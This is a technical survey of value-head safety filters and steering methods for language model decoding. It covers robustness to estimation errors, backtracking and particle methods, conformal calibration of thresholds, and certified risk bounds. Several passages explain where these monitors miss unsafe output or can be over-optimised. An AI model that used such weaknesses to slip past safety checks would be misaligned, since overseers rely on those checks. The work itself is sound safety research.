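The four tokens from the earlier example have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and values of 0.90, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10. With c = 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1, the filter can misjudge only token 3, whose estimate could be as high as 0.55. The estimate for token 2 can fall to 0.50, but that still passes. If token 3 passes too, its probability after filtering is 0.15/0.95 = 0.158. The worst case for tilting is when the estimate is too low for token 1 and too high for the other three.

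| Rule | Limit tanh(λη/2) | Worst distance here | Average value, no errors | Average value, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, c = 0.5 | – | 0.158 | 0.788 | 0.734 |
| Tilting, λ = 2 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.751 |
| Tilting, λ = 10 | 0.462 | 0.165 | 0.890 | 0.838 |

The mild tilt is more robust than the filter and the strong tilt is slightly less robust, so neither rule is always more robust. Small changes to the example can reverse the order. If token 3 had a value of 0.35, an error of 0.1 could not affect the filter. If the errors could be slightly larger than 0.1, token 2 might fall below the threshold, and the filter's worst distance would rise to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The distances for tilting would barely change.

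A method can be less robust in this sense and still be safer. Estimation errors move the strong tilt furthest from its error-free version, but even with the worst errors, its average value is higher than the filter's with no errors.

Estimation errors harm a filter most at prefixes where few candidates should pass. Suppose that 2% of the next-token probability belongs to tokens with a value of 0.9 and the other 98% to tokens with a value of 0.4, and that the head's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a threshold of c = 0.5, only 2.3% of the bad tokens pass. But the bad tokens have so much more of the probability to begin with that they make up 53% of what the filter accepts.

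### When filtering has a proven advantage

Einbinder and colleagues give two arguments that filtering is more robust than tilting. One follows from the formulas above: if the true values lie far enough from the threshold, the filter's worst distance is smaller, and the gap widens as λ grows. The other compares the average true value of the chosen token, under three assumptions:

- The tilting decoder adjusts λ at every step so that the average *estimated* value is exactly c.
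- Under the base model, the average value of the next token is below c, and so is the average estimate.
- Every error has size η and points towards the threshold, so the head underestimates good tokens and overestimates bad ones.

The filter's average is then higher by at least 2η(1 − M − P), where M is the filter's probability of choosing a token whose true value is below c, and P is the tilting decoder's probability of choosing a token whose true value is above c. The filter therefore has the higher average whenever M + P is less than 1.

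The second assumption can hold only at the very start of a response to a dangerous prompt, or after an error has let a bad token through. This is because the average value of the next token equals the value of the current prefix, and an exact filter never continues from a prefix with a value below c. The assumption fails in the four-token example, where the prefix has a value of 0.7025.

The first assumption gives the filter a higher average value before any errors, because every token it allows must have a value of at least c, while the tilt only has to reach c on average. One of the paper's simulations has 50 equally likely tokens, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c = 0.65. Without errors, the average value would be 0.827 for the filter and 0.650 for the tilt. With errors of 0.2, these averages fall to 0.729 and 0.618. The filter's average is still 0.111 higher, as the proposition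 predicts, but it has fallen about three times as much as the tilt's. So it is more accurate to say that the filter keeps its lead despite the errors than that it resists them better.

Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge how artificial these errors are. With random errors of the same size, the gap stays close to its error-free level.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

ARGS, the filter's fallback and most searches over passages choose the candidate with the highest score, which favours candidates that the head overestimates. Suppose that all the candidates have the same true value and that the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner is then the candidate with the highest error. The largest of 8 standard normal draws averages 1.42 and the largest of 40 averages 2.16, so the winning score is too high by an average of about 0.07 with 8 candidates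 and 0.11 with 40.

With equal true values the choice itself does no harm, though anyone who reads the winning score will think the text safer than it is. If the true values differ a little, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 40 will look about 0.116 better than average and really be 0.016 better. An exact head would have gained 0.043. (Forty draws from a language model often contain the same token several times, with the same score each time, so the effective number of candidates is usually smaller.)

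Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is harmful but the head scores it 0.99, while correctly scoring all the others 0.90. A decoder that picks the highest-scoring of 8 candidates will pick a harmful one 7.7% of the time. With 40 candidates, this rises to 33%, so the extra computation makes the output worse. A filter that keeps the first passing candidate picks a harmful one 1% of the time, and tilting with λ = 10 does so 2.4% of the time.

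The same problem affects choices between finished responses. Hariri and colleagues describe how Best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because always taking the highest learned score can over-optimise a flawed score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) makes the same point about searches over partial answers, where a wider search may not help. It gives this as a reason to accept candidates at random, in proportion to their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

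### How the shifts add up over a response

Imagine two decoders writing the same response, one with true values and one with estimates, and let them share random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. At a prefix where the total variation distance is δ, they can pick the same token with probability 1 − δ. The chance that they ever part is then at most the sum of the distances along the way:

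TV(whole responses) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T,

where each δ is the largest distance possible at that position. The two decoders' safety rates can't differ by more than this either. A distance of 0.002 per token, which sounds negligible, allows a total of 0.6 over 300 tokens. (Multiplying the chances of agreement instead of adding the distances gives a slightly tighter limit, 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ = 0.45.)

The bound is nearly useless for actual heads. Keeping the distance below 0.002 with λ = 2 would require errors of at most 0.002, but the heads tested so far have average calibration errors of 0.13 to 0.20. With errors of 0.1, the sum exceeds 1 after eleven tokens.

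The real effect may be much smaller, because at most positions in an ordinary response every likely token is far above the threshold and the filter's distance is zero. Errors at different positions also partly cancel. In addition, the total variation distance counts every change of wording, including the great majority that don't affect safety.

However, the bound applies only if η holds at every prefix the decoder reaches, and a steered decoder reaches prefixes that the base model rarely writes. The head was trained on few such prefixes, so its errors on them are probably larger.

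### Good estimates that still fail

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give two small examples of how errors accumulate. Their decoder multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by the corresponding estimated value. This is the FUDGE rule, which keeps acceptable responses in the same proportions as in the base model when the values are exact.

In the first example, the base model writes a, b or # with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no #. The head is exact except that it overestimates the value of every prefix ending in a by a small factor. With a 10% overestimate, the decoder writes a 52.4% of the time (1.1/2.1) instead of half the time. The distance from the correct distribution is about 0.32 after 300 symbols and about 0.81 after 3,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion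 to the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum. Adding up the distances at each step gives an upper bound of 7.1 after 300 symbols, far above the actual 0.32.

No response in this example contains a #, so the decoder makes no "safety" error, but it doesn't preserve the base model's balance between acceptable responses. This matters if steering should leave the model's style and content alone, but may not if the only goal is harmless output.

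The second example is more worrying for safety. The symbols are 0 and 1, the target distribution contains 73% ones, and the head gives each prefix the value that was correct one symbol earlier. Its estimates are always within a factor of two of the true value. But every candidate for the next symbol gets the same score, so the decoder behaves exactly like the base model and writes 50% ones. A value head trained with a penalty on jumps can have a milder form of this delay.

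Rohatgi and colleagues identify one kind of error that doesn't build up over the length of the response. If the estimates are the exact values for some other final label, the error in the finished responses is no larger than the difference between the labels. A head that predicted a fallible judge perfectly would therefore pass on the judge's mistakes without multiplying them. An ordinary trained head's estimates need not be the exact values for any label, because nothing in its loss forces the estimate at a prefix to equal the average of the estimates one token later.

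### Backtracking

The delayed head contains the right information, but it arrives one symbol late. A decoder that could delete the last symbol could still use it. Rohatgi and colleagues build an algorithm, VGB, on this idea. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. At each step it stays where it is with probability ½, a technical device that makes the walk settle down. Otherwise it chooses among these moves:

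- delete the last token, with weight V̂(current prefix);
- append token z, with weight p(z) × V̂(prefix after z).

At the prefix in the four-token example, exact values give deletion a weight of 0.7025 and the four possible additions weights of 0.45, 0.18, 0.0675 and 0.005, which also add up to 0.7025. The walk therefore deletes as often as it adds. Because exact values don't drift, this is true at every unfinished prefix after the first token. If the head overestimates the prefix, for example by giving it 0.9 when the estimates for its continuations average 0.3, three in four moves from that prefix will be deletions.

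In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a prefix and its extension equally often in both directions, so the time it spends at a finished response is proportional to the response's base probability times its final score. The estimates for unfinished prefixes don't affect how this time is divided among finished responses. If the final score is the true label and the walk can still reach every acceptable response, it ends up with the correct distribution over finished responses however poor the estimates are, although errors make the walk take longer.

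Sinclair and Jerrum introduced such a walk in 1989 to turn approximate counting into approximate sampling. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random processes that can rewind.

### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem assumes that the algorithm has the exact score of every finished response and that every estimate for an unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The distribution over finished responses then gets as close to the target as the user likes after a number of steps that grows like H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the length of the response. Greater accuracy adds only a logarithmic factor. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the user may have to run it on the order of H times, for a total of about H³ steps. A known modification reduces the total to about H².

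For a response of 300 tokens, H² is 90,000 steps, before constants. A simpler way to get the same distribution is to let the base model write whole responses until the judge accepts one. This takes 1/V attempts on average, where V is the value of the prompt, or 1.16 attempts at a value of 0.86, which is about the average for HH-RLHF. Backtracking starts to look competitive only when the value falls to about 0.003, where 300 attempts of 300 tokens also take 90,000 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues had in mind tasks where acceptable responses are extremely rare, but they are not that rare for most safety prompts. Neither method works for a service that shows each token as soon as it is written.

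A token in this theory can also be a whole passage. With ten passages of 30 tokens each, H² is only 100, which is much more practical.

The assumption about a factor of 1 + ε is also stricter than it sounds. An error of 0.05 is minor when the true value is 0.9, but when the true value is 0.01, it may turn the estimate into 0.06, six times the true value, or into 0, which prevents the walk from reaching any safe ending beyond that prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that limiting the absolute difference between estimate and value is not enough in general. Suppose a response consists of 40 binary symbols and only one response is acceptable. A head that returns 0 throughout the first half and exact values afterwards is never wrong by more than a millionth, but any decoder that relies on it must guess the first half.

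For an ordinary safety prompt, adding the maximum error to every estimate is enough for a weaker guarantee, provided that the errors never exceed a fraction ε of the prompt's value. For example, if the prompt's value is 0.8 and the errors are at most 0.05, a developer would add 0.05 to every estimate. The method stops being useful when the prompt's value is as small as the errors, so it fails on the most dangerous prompts.

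The weaker guarantee replaces the limit at every prefix with a limit on the average ratio over prefixes from the target distribution, and it doesn't need the true final score. It ensures only that most responses in the target distribution keep a reasonable share of their proper probability, and the number of steps grows like H⁵. Developers normally measure accuracy on the base model's own responses, but this isn't sufficient because the steered decoder may often reach prefixes that were too rare in those responses to affect the measured accuracy.

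### Experiments with backtracking, and other corrections

The experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues support the theory on a small scale. For the language model tasks, they trained small networks on the model's pooled hidden states, so their estimators resemble value heads. In one test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, using one decoder with backtracking and one without. Both had access to the true score at the last position. The error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with backtracking and 92 without it (standard errors 8 and 7). The distribution of object types and the share of distinct test cases were about the same for both. None of the tasks concerned safety. The practical version of the backtracking decoder stops at the first finished response, which can bias the output in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

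A decoder can also correct errors without deleting anything, by writing many responses side by side. After each token it drops some of those whose estimated value has fallen and copies some of those whose value has risen. Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo, and the partial responses are its particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with N particles the distance from the target is at most

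√(H² × C × (D + 1)/N).

C is the largest factor by which the true value can rise in one step, and D measures how far the estimated values distort the distribution of prefixes. The errors need to be small only on average, and the particles can run in parallel. But with H = 300, C = 2 and a perfect head (D = 0), guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would take 18 million particles, or 20,000 with ten long passages. These are upper limits, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

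Golowich and colleagues also tested whether the theory predicts results. On an artificial task in which they controlled the target, more accurate estimates gave a more accurate distribution. On mathematics problems, 32 particles beat the best of 32 complete attempts on most of the Math500 benchmark, but the accuracy of the estimates didn't predict success, and less accurate estimates often went with more correct answers. They don't explain why, but this is a good reason not to judge a head only by how close its estimates are to the true value.

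Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study the Bellman error, the mismatch between the estimate at one step and the average estimate at the next. If this error is at most about 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows only as a power of T, but with larger errors it can grow exponentially. They also prove that a decoder that follows a single path without revising it can't come arbitrarily close to the target unless its scores are perfect. Adding a standard accept-or-reject step removes this limit, with computation that grows like T³.

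The principle seems to apply to other kinds of generator. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies a backtracking correction to models that generate by repeatedly adding and removing noise. Larger errors in the score slowed the method down but left the final distribution about equally accurate, whereas the distributions from rival methods remained distorted.

### The noise-injection test

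The most direct safety evidence comes from Einbinder and colleagues, who added normally distributed noise to their value head's estimates at every decoding step. They set the noise's standard deviation to a multiple of the score's spread within a response. The table shows the share of safe responses.

| Dataset | Rule | No noise | 0.25 × spread | 0.5 × | 1 × | 2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filtering | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
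| HH-RLHF | Tilting | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filtering | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tilting | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | Filtering | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails | Tilting | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

Filtering was safer than tilting in 14 of the 15 settings, but it was already ahead in all three settings without added noise, so its lead doesn't show that it handles noise better. If anything, the noise hurt filtering more. When the noise equals the score's spread, filtering has lost 0.010, 0.085 and 0.035 on the three datasets, while tilting has lost 0.015 on HH-RLHF and gained 0.030 and 0.015 on the others.

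The one-step formula would suggest this, because the test used a tilt of only λ = 0.2. At that strength, errors of 0.1 can shift the distribution of the next token by at most 0.01. The tilt is nearly immune to noise because it is so weak, which is also why it does so little for safety.

Most of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. The standard errors are around 0.02, and the results don't fall steadily as noise increases. On HH-RLHF, filtering did best with the most noise. The one clear loss is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where filtering dropped from 0.935 to 0.850, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

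A filter also recovers easily from fresh random noise. If it rejects a good token by accident, it draws again from the same base model and usually gets another good one. But a head that consistently misestimates the safety of one type of request makes the same mistake on every draw and at every step. The test doesn't include consistent errors like these, and it doesn't include delays.

The safety rate also may not show how the noise affects harmless responses. Suppose every token of a safe response has a score of 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each token then has a 6.7% chance of rejection, and over 300 tokens the filter is practically certain to intervene at least once. The response may well stay safe, but it will differ from what the base model would have written. Einbinder and colleagues don't report how many responses the noisy filter changed.

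## Setting the threshold and limiting unnecessary interventions

A filter changes a response as soon as one token's value falls below the threshold c. Some of these responses would have recovered and ended safely, so changing them was unnecessary. To choose c, a developer needs to know what share of safe responses ever fall below it. A short calculation gives an upper limit on that share if the values are exact, but with a learned head the developer has to measure it on held-out responses.

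### The limit for exact values

In their proof, Einbinder and colleagues track the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. These odds rise as V falls, from 0.25 at V = 0.8 to 1 at V = 0.5. V is therefore below c exactly when the odds are above (1 − c)/c.

Among safe responses the value tends to rise, but the odds of an unsafe ending don't drift. In the small tree from the first section, 800 of 1,000 responses are safe. Of these, 125 begin with token A, where the odds are 1, and 675 begin with token B, where they are 1/9. The average is

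(125 × 1 + 675 × 1/9) ÷ 800 = 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25,

which is also the odds at the prompt. The same holds at any prefix. Among safe responses, token z comes next with probability p(z)V(z)/V, so the average odds one token later are

Σ [p(z)V(z)/V] × [(1 − V(z))/V(z)] = Σ p(z)(1 − V(z))/V = (1 − V)/V.

The last step uses the fact that V itself doesn't drift under the base model. (Tokens with a value of exactly 0 never occur in safe responses and drop out of the sum. The average odds then fall, which does the argument no harm.)

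Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. For example, if gamblers each start with $1, play only fair games, never borrow, and stop if they reach $4, their average holdings stay at $1, so at most a quarter of them can ever have $4.

Here the odds start at (1 − p)/p, where p is the value at the prompt, and the filter intervenes when they pass (1 − c)/c. Therefore

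P(value below c at some token, given a safe ending) ≤ (1 − p)/p × c/(1 − c).

If every prompt leads to a safe response 86% of the time, the first factor is 0.14/0.86 = 0.163, and the limits are:

| Threshold c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses disturbed, at most | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% | 100% |

Markov's inequality, a simpler result, gives the same limits for any one token chosen in advance. But a filter checks every token, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that a limit for each fixed time is not enough for a monitor that checks after every step. If each token has a 7% limit, the sum exceeds 100% at the fifteenth token. Ville's inequality gives a 7% limit for the whole response, however long it is.

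Prompts differ in safety, so the theorem averages (1 − p)/p over the prompts that produced the safe responses. Because safer prompts produce more of those responses, the average is (1 − P)/P, where P is the overall safe rate. The limits in the table therefore apply to any dataset that is 86% safe, whatever its mix of prompts. The share of safe responses that the filter actually disturbs may be much lower. Suppose 80% of prompts have a value of 0.99 and the rest have a value of 0.34, which again gives 86% overall. At c = 0.5, the filter can disturb at most 1% of the safe responses to the first kind of prompt. Even if it disturbs every safe response to the second kind, the total is about 9% of all safe responses, below the 16% limit.

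The trade-off between safety and unnecessary interventions exists only because real filters are imperfect. With exact values, even a threshold of 0.01 would make every response safe, provided that the decoder could always find acceptable tokens, and it would disturb at most 0.2% of the responses that would have been safe anyway.

### Why the limit fails for a learned head

The limit may not hold if the learned score is too low. For example, if the score perfectly fits Einbinder and colleagues' focal loss, a threshold of 0.5 on the score is equivalent to a threshold of 0.7 on the value, so the limit on disturbed safe responses is 38% instead of 16%.

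Random fluctuations in the score are more harmful, because each dip is another chance to cross the threshold and trigger an unnecessary intervention. The formula has no term for this noise, since it is based on the assumption that every fall in the value is a real change in the forecast.

One repair is to build a different quantity that does behave like a fair game. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises such a method, E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues. It divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failed response by their likelihood in a successful one. Among successful responses, this ratio behaves like a fair game even if the scores are poor estimates of the value. Ville's inequality therefore applies again, and raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. However, the developer must know how whole sequences of scores are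 distributed, and in practice can only estimate this. E-valuator also has a version with a calibrated threshold, which is less conservative but can exceed the false-alarm limit if the calibration sample is unlucky.

### Calibrating on the lowest scores

Einbinder and colleagues avoid the fair-game property altogether. A filter disturbs a response if and only if the lowest score in it is below the threshold, so one number per response is enough. Their procedure is:

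1. Let the base model answer held-out prompts, and keep the n responses that the judge labels safe.
2. Score every token of each response and record the lowest score.
3. For a limit α, choose the highest threshold that leaves at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these minima below it. (The half-brackets mean rounding down.)

The HH-RLHF experiment started with 1,000 examples, of which about 860 were safe. With a limit of 5%, (860 + 1) × 0.05 = 43.05, which rounds down to 43. The threshold is therefore the 43rd lowest minimum, so at most 42 minima fall below it.

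This works because, if a new safe response comes from the same source as the other 860, its minimum is equally likely to have any of the 861 ranks. The filter intervenes only if that minimum is among the lowest 43, which has a chance of 43/861, or 4.99%. The formula subtracts one because allowing 43 old minima below the threshold, exactly 5% of 860, would raise the chance to 44/861, or 5.1%.

This is a special case of a theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which covers any bounded loss that only rises or only falls as a setting increases. Here the loss is 1 if the filter intervenes on a safe response and 0 otherwise, and raising the threshold can never lower it.

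The theorem also requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new responses together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one stream of prompts meet this condition. If ten responses all answer the same prompt and later users will ask something else, the condition generally fails, because the ten minima will tend to be alike.

### What the guarantee covers

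The limit holds for any head. Even a head that returned random numbers would disturb at most 5% of safe responses, but it would catch no more than about 5% of the unsafe ones. Calibration fixes only the false-alarm rate, so the detection rate depends on the quality of the head. A better head allows a higher threshold under the same limit.

So the guarantee doesn't cover the unsafe responses that the filter misses, or the text it writes to replace the ones it catches. The guarantee also has several narrower gaps.

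The 5% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new responses, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. For any particular set of 860, the true rate is fixed, and could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.5%. A larger set narrows this range. With fewer than 19 safe responses, the rule can't produce a threshold for a 5% limit.

The 5% limit also applies to an average over topics. If 4% of safe responses are about drug doses and the head scores every one of them below the threshold, the filter can disturb all of them and still meet the limit. I expect this to matter more to most operators than the sampling error, and they can check for it by calculating the percentage of safe responses disturbed in each topic.

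An answer counts as "safe" if the judge labels it safe. If the judge wrongly labels an answer unsafe because it quotes a slur, that answer is left out of the calibration set, so a filter can block every such answer without exceeding the limit on unnecessary interventions.

Finally, live responses must be exchangeable with the calibration responses. This can fail if users' prompts change after calibration or if the software differs. Einbinder and colleagues get the scores for each calibration response from one forward pass, but HenDav found that hidden states from a single pass can differ from those during decoding. It is safest to record the minima while the base model generates each response, using the live system's serving software, sampling settings and maximum length.

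A developer with separate heads for several kinds of harm can divide the limit between them, for example 2% for one head and 3% for another. Einbinder and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

### The price on HH-RLHF

Einbinder and colleagues found that the rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen limit on all three of their datasets. This makes it possible to estimate how many of the changed responses were originally unsafe. The last column of the table adds this estimate to the earlier results for HH-RLHF.

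| Limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Unchanged responses | Unsafe responses that the filter changed, per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.84 | – | 100% | – |
| 5% | 0.830 | 0.500 | 83.2% | 13 |
| 25% | 0.895 | 0.475 | 63.6% | 15 |
| 45% | 0.935 | 0.450 | 44.2% | 18 |
| 65% | 0.960 | 0.430 | 31.4% | 14 |
| 85% | 0.960 | 0.420 | 12.8% | 16 |

At the 5% limit, the filter changed 16.8 responses in 100. About 84 in 100 responses were safe, and 5% of 84 is 4.2, so the other 12.6 changed responses must have been unsafe. The base model writes only about 16 unsafe responses in 100, so the gap between that figure and the estimate of 18 indicates the size of the sampling error.

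Even at 5%, then, the filter seems to have intervened on roughly four in five unsafe responses, yet harmlessness did not improve. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 80 candidates per token instead of 40 gave harmlessness between 0.820 and 0.835, so this is not a matter of one unlucky run. Most of the changed responses probably ended badly again. (The estimate would be too high if some responses changed for other reasons, such as rounding differences in the software.)

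A low threshold rules out only the worst tokens. The decoder may replace a token with a value of 0.1 with one valued at 0.3, after which the base model would still produce an unsafe response 70% of the time, and an inaccurate value head can miss the later decline. On HH-RLHF, a higher limit appears to help mainly by producing better replacements, since the filter already catches most unsafe responses at a limit of 5%.

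These better replacements require many more unnecessary changes. Each 20-percentage-point increase in the limit makes the filter rewrite about 17 more safe responses per 100. Raising the limit from 5% to 25% removes 6.5 unsafe responses per 100, and the next three increases remove 4, 2.5 and 0. At a limit of 45%, harmlessness reaches about 0.93, and the filter has rewritten roughly 38 safe responses per 100 to remove 9.5 unsafe ones.

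Whether that is too many depends on how much a rewrite worsens a response. Helpfulness fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the 5% and 45% limits, with standard errors of 0.035. An operator who cares about harm but not about exact wording might accept the 45% limit, even though it allows many safe responses to be rewritten.

### The released value-steer head

The head that HenDav released for the value-steer plugin shows the same conflict. Its scores measure risk, with 1 for unsafe, so the filter rejects candidates that score above the threshold. The release comes with a calibrated threshold of about 0.80 and a recommended hand-set threshold of 0.3. On the safety scale used here, these are about 0.20 and 0.70, respectively.

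The calibrated threshold triggers few interventions and leaves the unsafe rate almost unchanged, so HenDav advises against using it for steering. Safety thresholds of 0.30 or lower did no better than the base model and sometimes did slightly worse.

The hand-set threshold does work. On 2,178 unseen prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with eight candidates per token, it gave these results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3:

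| | Unsafe rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.462 | 0.532 |
| Safety threshold 0.70 | 0.359 | 0.466 |

The filter removed 22% of the unsafe responses, and with so many prompts, a reduction that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A Llama-3.1-8B judge supplied both the training labels and the test labels, so the judge's systematic errors also affect the 22% figure. The helpfulness score comes from an unrelated reward model.

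The threshold of 0.70 was chosen by hand and has no guarantee. The Ville limit would be useless here even with an exact head. Only 53.8% of the unsteered responses were safe, so the formula gives 0.462/0.538 × 0.7/0.3 = 2.0, or a limit of 200% on a rate that can't exceed 100%. A developer can still estimate the unnecessary intervention rate directly by measuring the share of held-out safe responses whose lowest score is below 0.70.

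### LARA's calibrated penalty

Other methods calibrate against harm itself. (InferenceGuard's theorem also concerns safety directly, but it assumes a decoder that minimises its cost exactly.) Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start with two models that score finished responses, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Their method, LARA, looks for the most helpful behaviour whose average cost stays within a budget, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. It combines the two scores into one,

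reward − μ × cost,

and calibration consists of finding the right μ.

For a given μ, the ideal decoder multiplies the base probability of each whole response by the exponential of its combined score divided by β. Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two equally likely responses. One has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With μ = 0, the more helpful response gets a probability of 0.73, and the average cost is 0.46. If the budget is 0, μ has to be 0.5, which gives both responses a score of 1.5 and a probability of one half, so the average cost is 0.

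The average cost never rises as μ grows, so a binary search finds the right μ quickly. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails with 20 responses each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a value near the top of the range of results as a precaution. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B when it wrote 20 responses and returned the one with the best combined score; lower costs mean less harm.

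| Budget for average cost | μ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The method met every achievable budget. The jump in μ at −4.50 is a useful warning that the base model can generate almost no safer responses.

The theory assumes that both scores are bounded and that some decoder can keep the cost below the budget. A further theorem bounds the error in estimating μ from a finite sample. It also requires the costs to keep varying across the search range, and its bound is too loose to be useful. For example, with 20 responses per prompt, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search that stops at μ = 1, one of the error terms is about 345, but the slope it is meant to control can never exceed 2. The measured costs are much better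 evidence that the calibration works.

Choosing the best of 20 responses is also not the same as sampling from the ideal decoder, though Chittepu and colleagues treat the expected-cost interpretation as exact for this method. For token-by-token decoding, where a value head would be used, they say the calibrated μ is only a heuristic. On 1,024 test prompts, all the token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model according to separate reward and cost models. Best-of-20 with the calibrated μ did best among the methods that leave the base model's weights unchanged. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model, did better.

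GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings to best-of-20 with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality, and its ratings of the two did have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. They may be right, but the penalty may also have improved the cost models' scores more than it improved safety.

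A budget for the average cost can be met even if a few responses are extremely unsafe. If 99 responses have a cost of −4.2 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −4.008, which meets a budget of −4.

### C-SafeGen's risk certificates

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a decoder after all its settings are fixed. The decoder runs on held-out prompts, and a guard model scores the finished responses. The risk of a response is 1 minus the probability that the guard assigns to "safe". Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities then use the average measured risk to put an upper limit on the true average risk, at a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 prompts and an average measured risk of 0.05, the limit at 95% confidence is just under 0.07.

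As written, the theorem bounds the risk of an individual response, but its proof bounds only the average risk. Suppose one response in twenty has a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. The average is then 0.05, so a certificate of 0.07 is correct for the average, but 5% of responses still have a risk of 1, no matter how high the stated confidence is.

Another theorem certifies several settings at once by dividing the permitted error among them. Kang and colleagues tested such settings on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, after adding text optimised to break the models' safety training. Every certified setting stayed below the target of 0.10 on both sets. Like conformal calibration, the certificates are valid only if future prompts resemble the held-out ones. They also depend on the guard's accuracy, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, and here the same guard is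 used both to steer the decoder and to measure its risk.

The decoder checks the text after each claim, roughly a sentence, and rewrites the claim if the guard flags it. This took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when it reused stored computations. Choosing the safest of ten full responses took more than 40 seconds and left a higher average risk.

Kang and colleagues also say that this decoder produces acceptable responses in the same relative proportions as the base model, as long as any response with an unsafe beginning counts as unsafe. This is not true in general. Suppose two safe opening claims, A and B, are equally likely, and half of A's continuations are unsafe but none of B's are. One third of the base model's safe responses then begin with A. The decoder rewrites only the last claim, so half of its responses begin with A. The mistake doesn't affect the certificates, because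 they measure the decoder's own output.

The same certificates could set the threshold of a value-head filter. They don't require the unsafe rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises, and a learned head doesn't guarantee that it will. The standard errors for HH-RLHF imply about 200 test prompts per setting. Suppose a developer tests all five settings in the table above for an unsafe rate below 10%, with 95% confidence overall. The 65% and 85% limits on unnecessary interventions would pass, with about 8 unsafe responses each. The 45% limit would fail with 13, although it might pass a larger test. The 5% limit left 17% of responses unsafe, so a developer using this head can't meet that limit and also keep the unsafe rate below 10%.

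## Checking whether the estimates still hold in use

A value head can become inaccurate without any change to its own weights. Its estimates depend on how the decoder continues the text, which model computes the hidden states, what kind of responses that model writes and how the judge labels them. The table lists the main ways these can change.

| Change | Visible sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
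| A decoder steers the text | Safe endings are more or less common than the scores predict | Continue steered prefixes with steering off | Add those prefixes to the training data |
| Live responses replace test responses | The alarm rate differs from the rate in testing | Label a sample of live responses, including some that raised no alarm | Recalibrate the threshold, or retrain on live responses |
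| The base model is updated | The intervention rate jumps or drops | Rescore stored text, then label fresh responses | Set a new threshold or train a new head |
| Responses get longer or include reasoning | Interventions become more common in long responses | Measure false alarms by length, and separately for reasoning and answer | Use separate thresholds, or retrain on long responses |
| The judge makes systematic errors | A second judge finds a smaller safety gain | Have people compare steered and unsteered responses | Correct the labels and retrain |

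### When steering makes the score too low or too high

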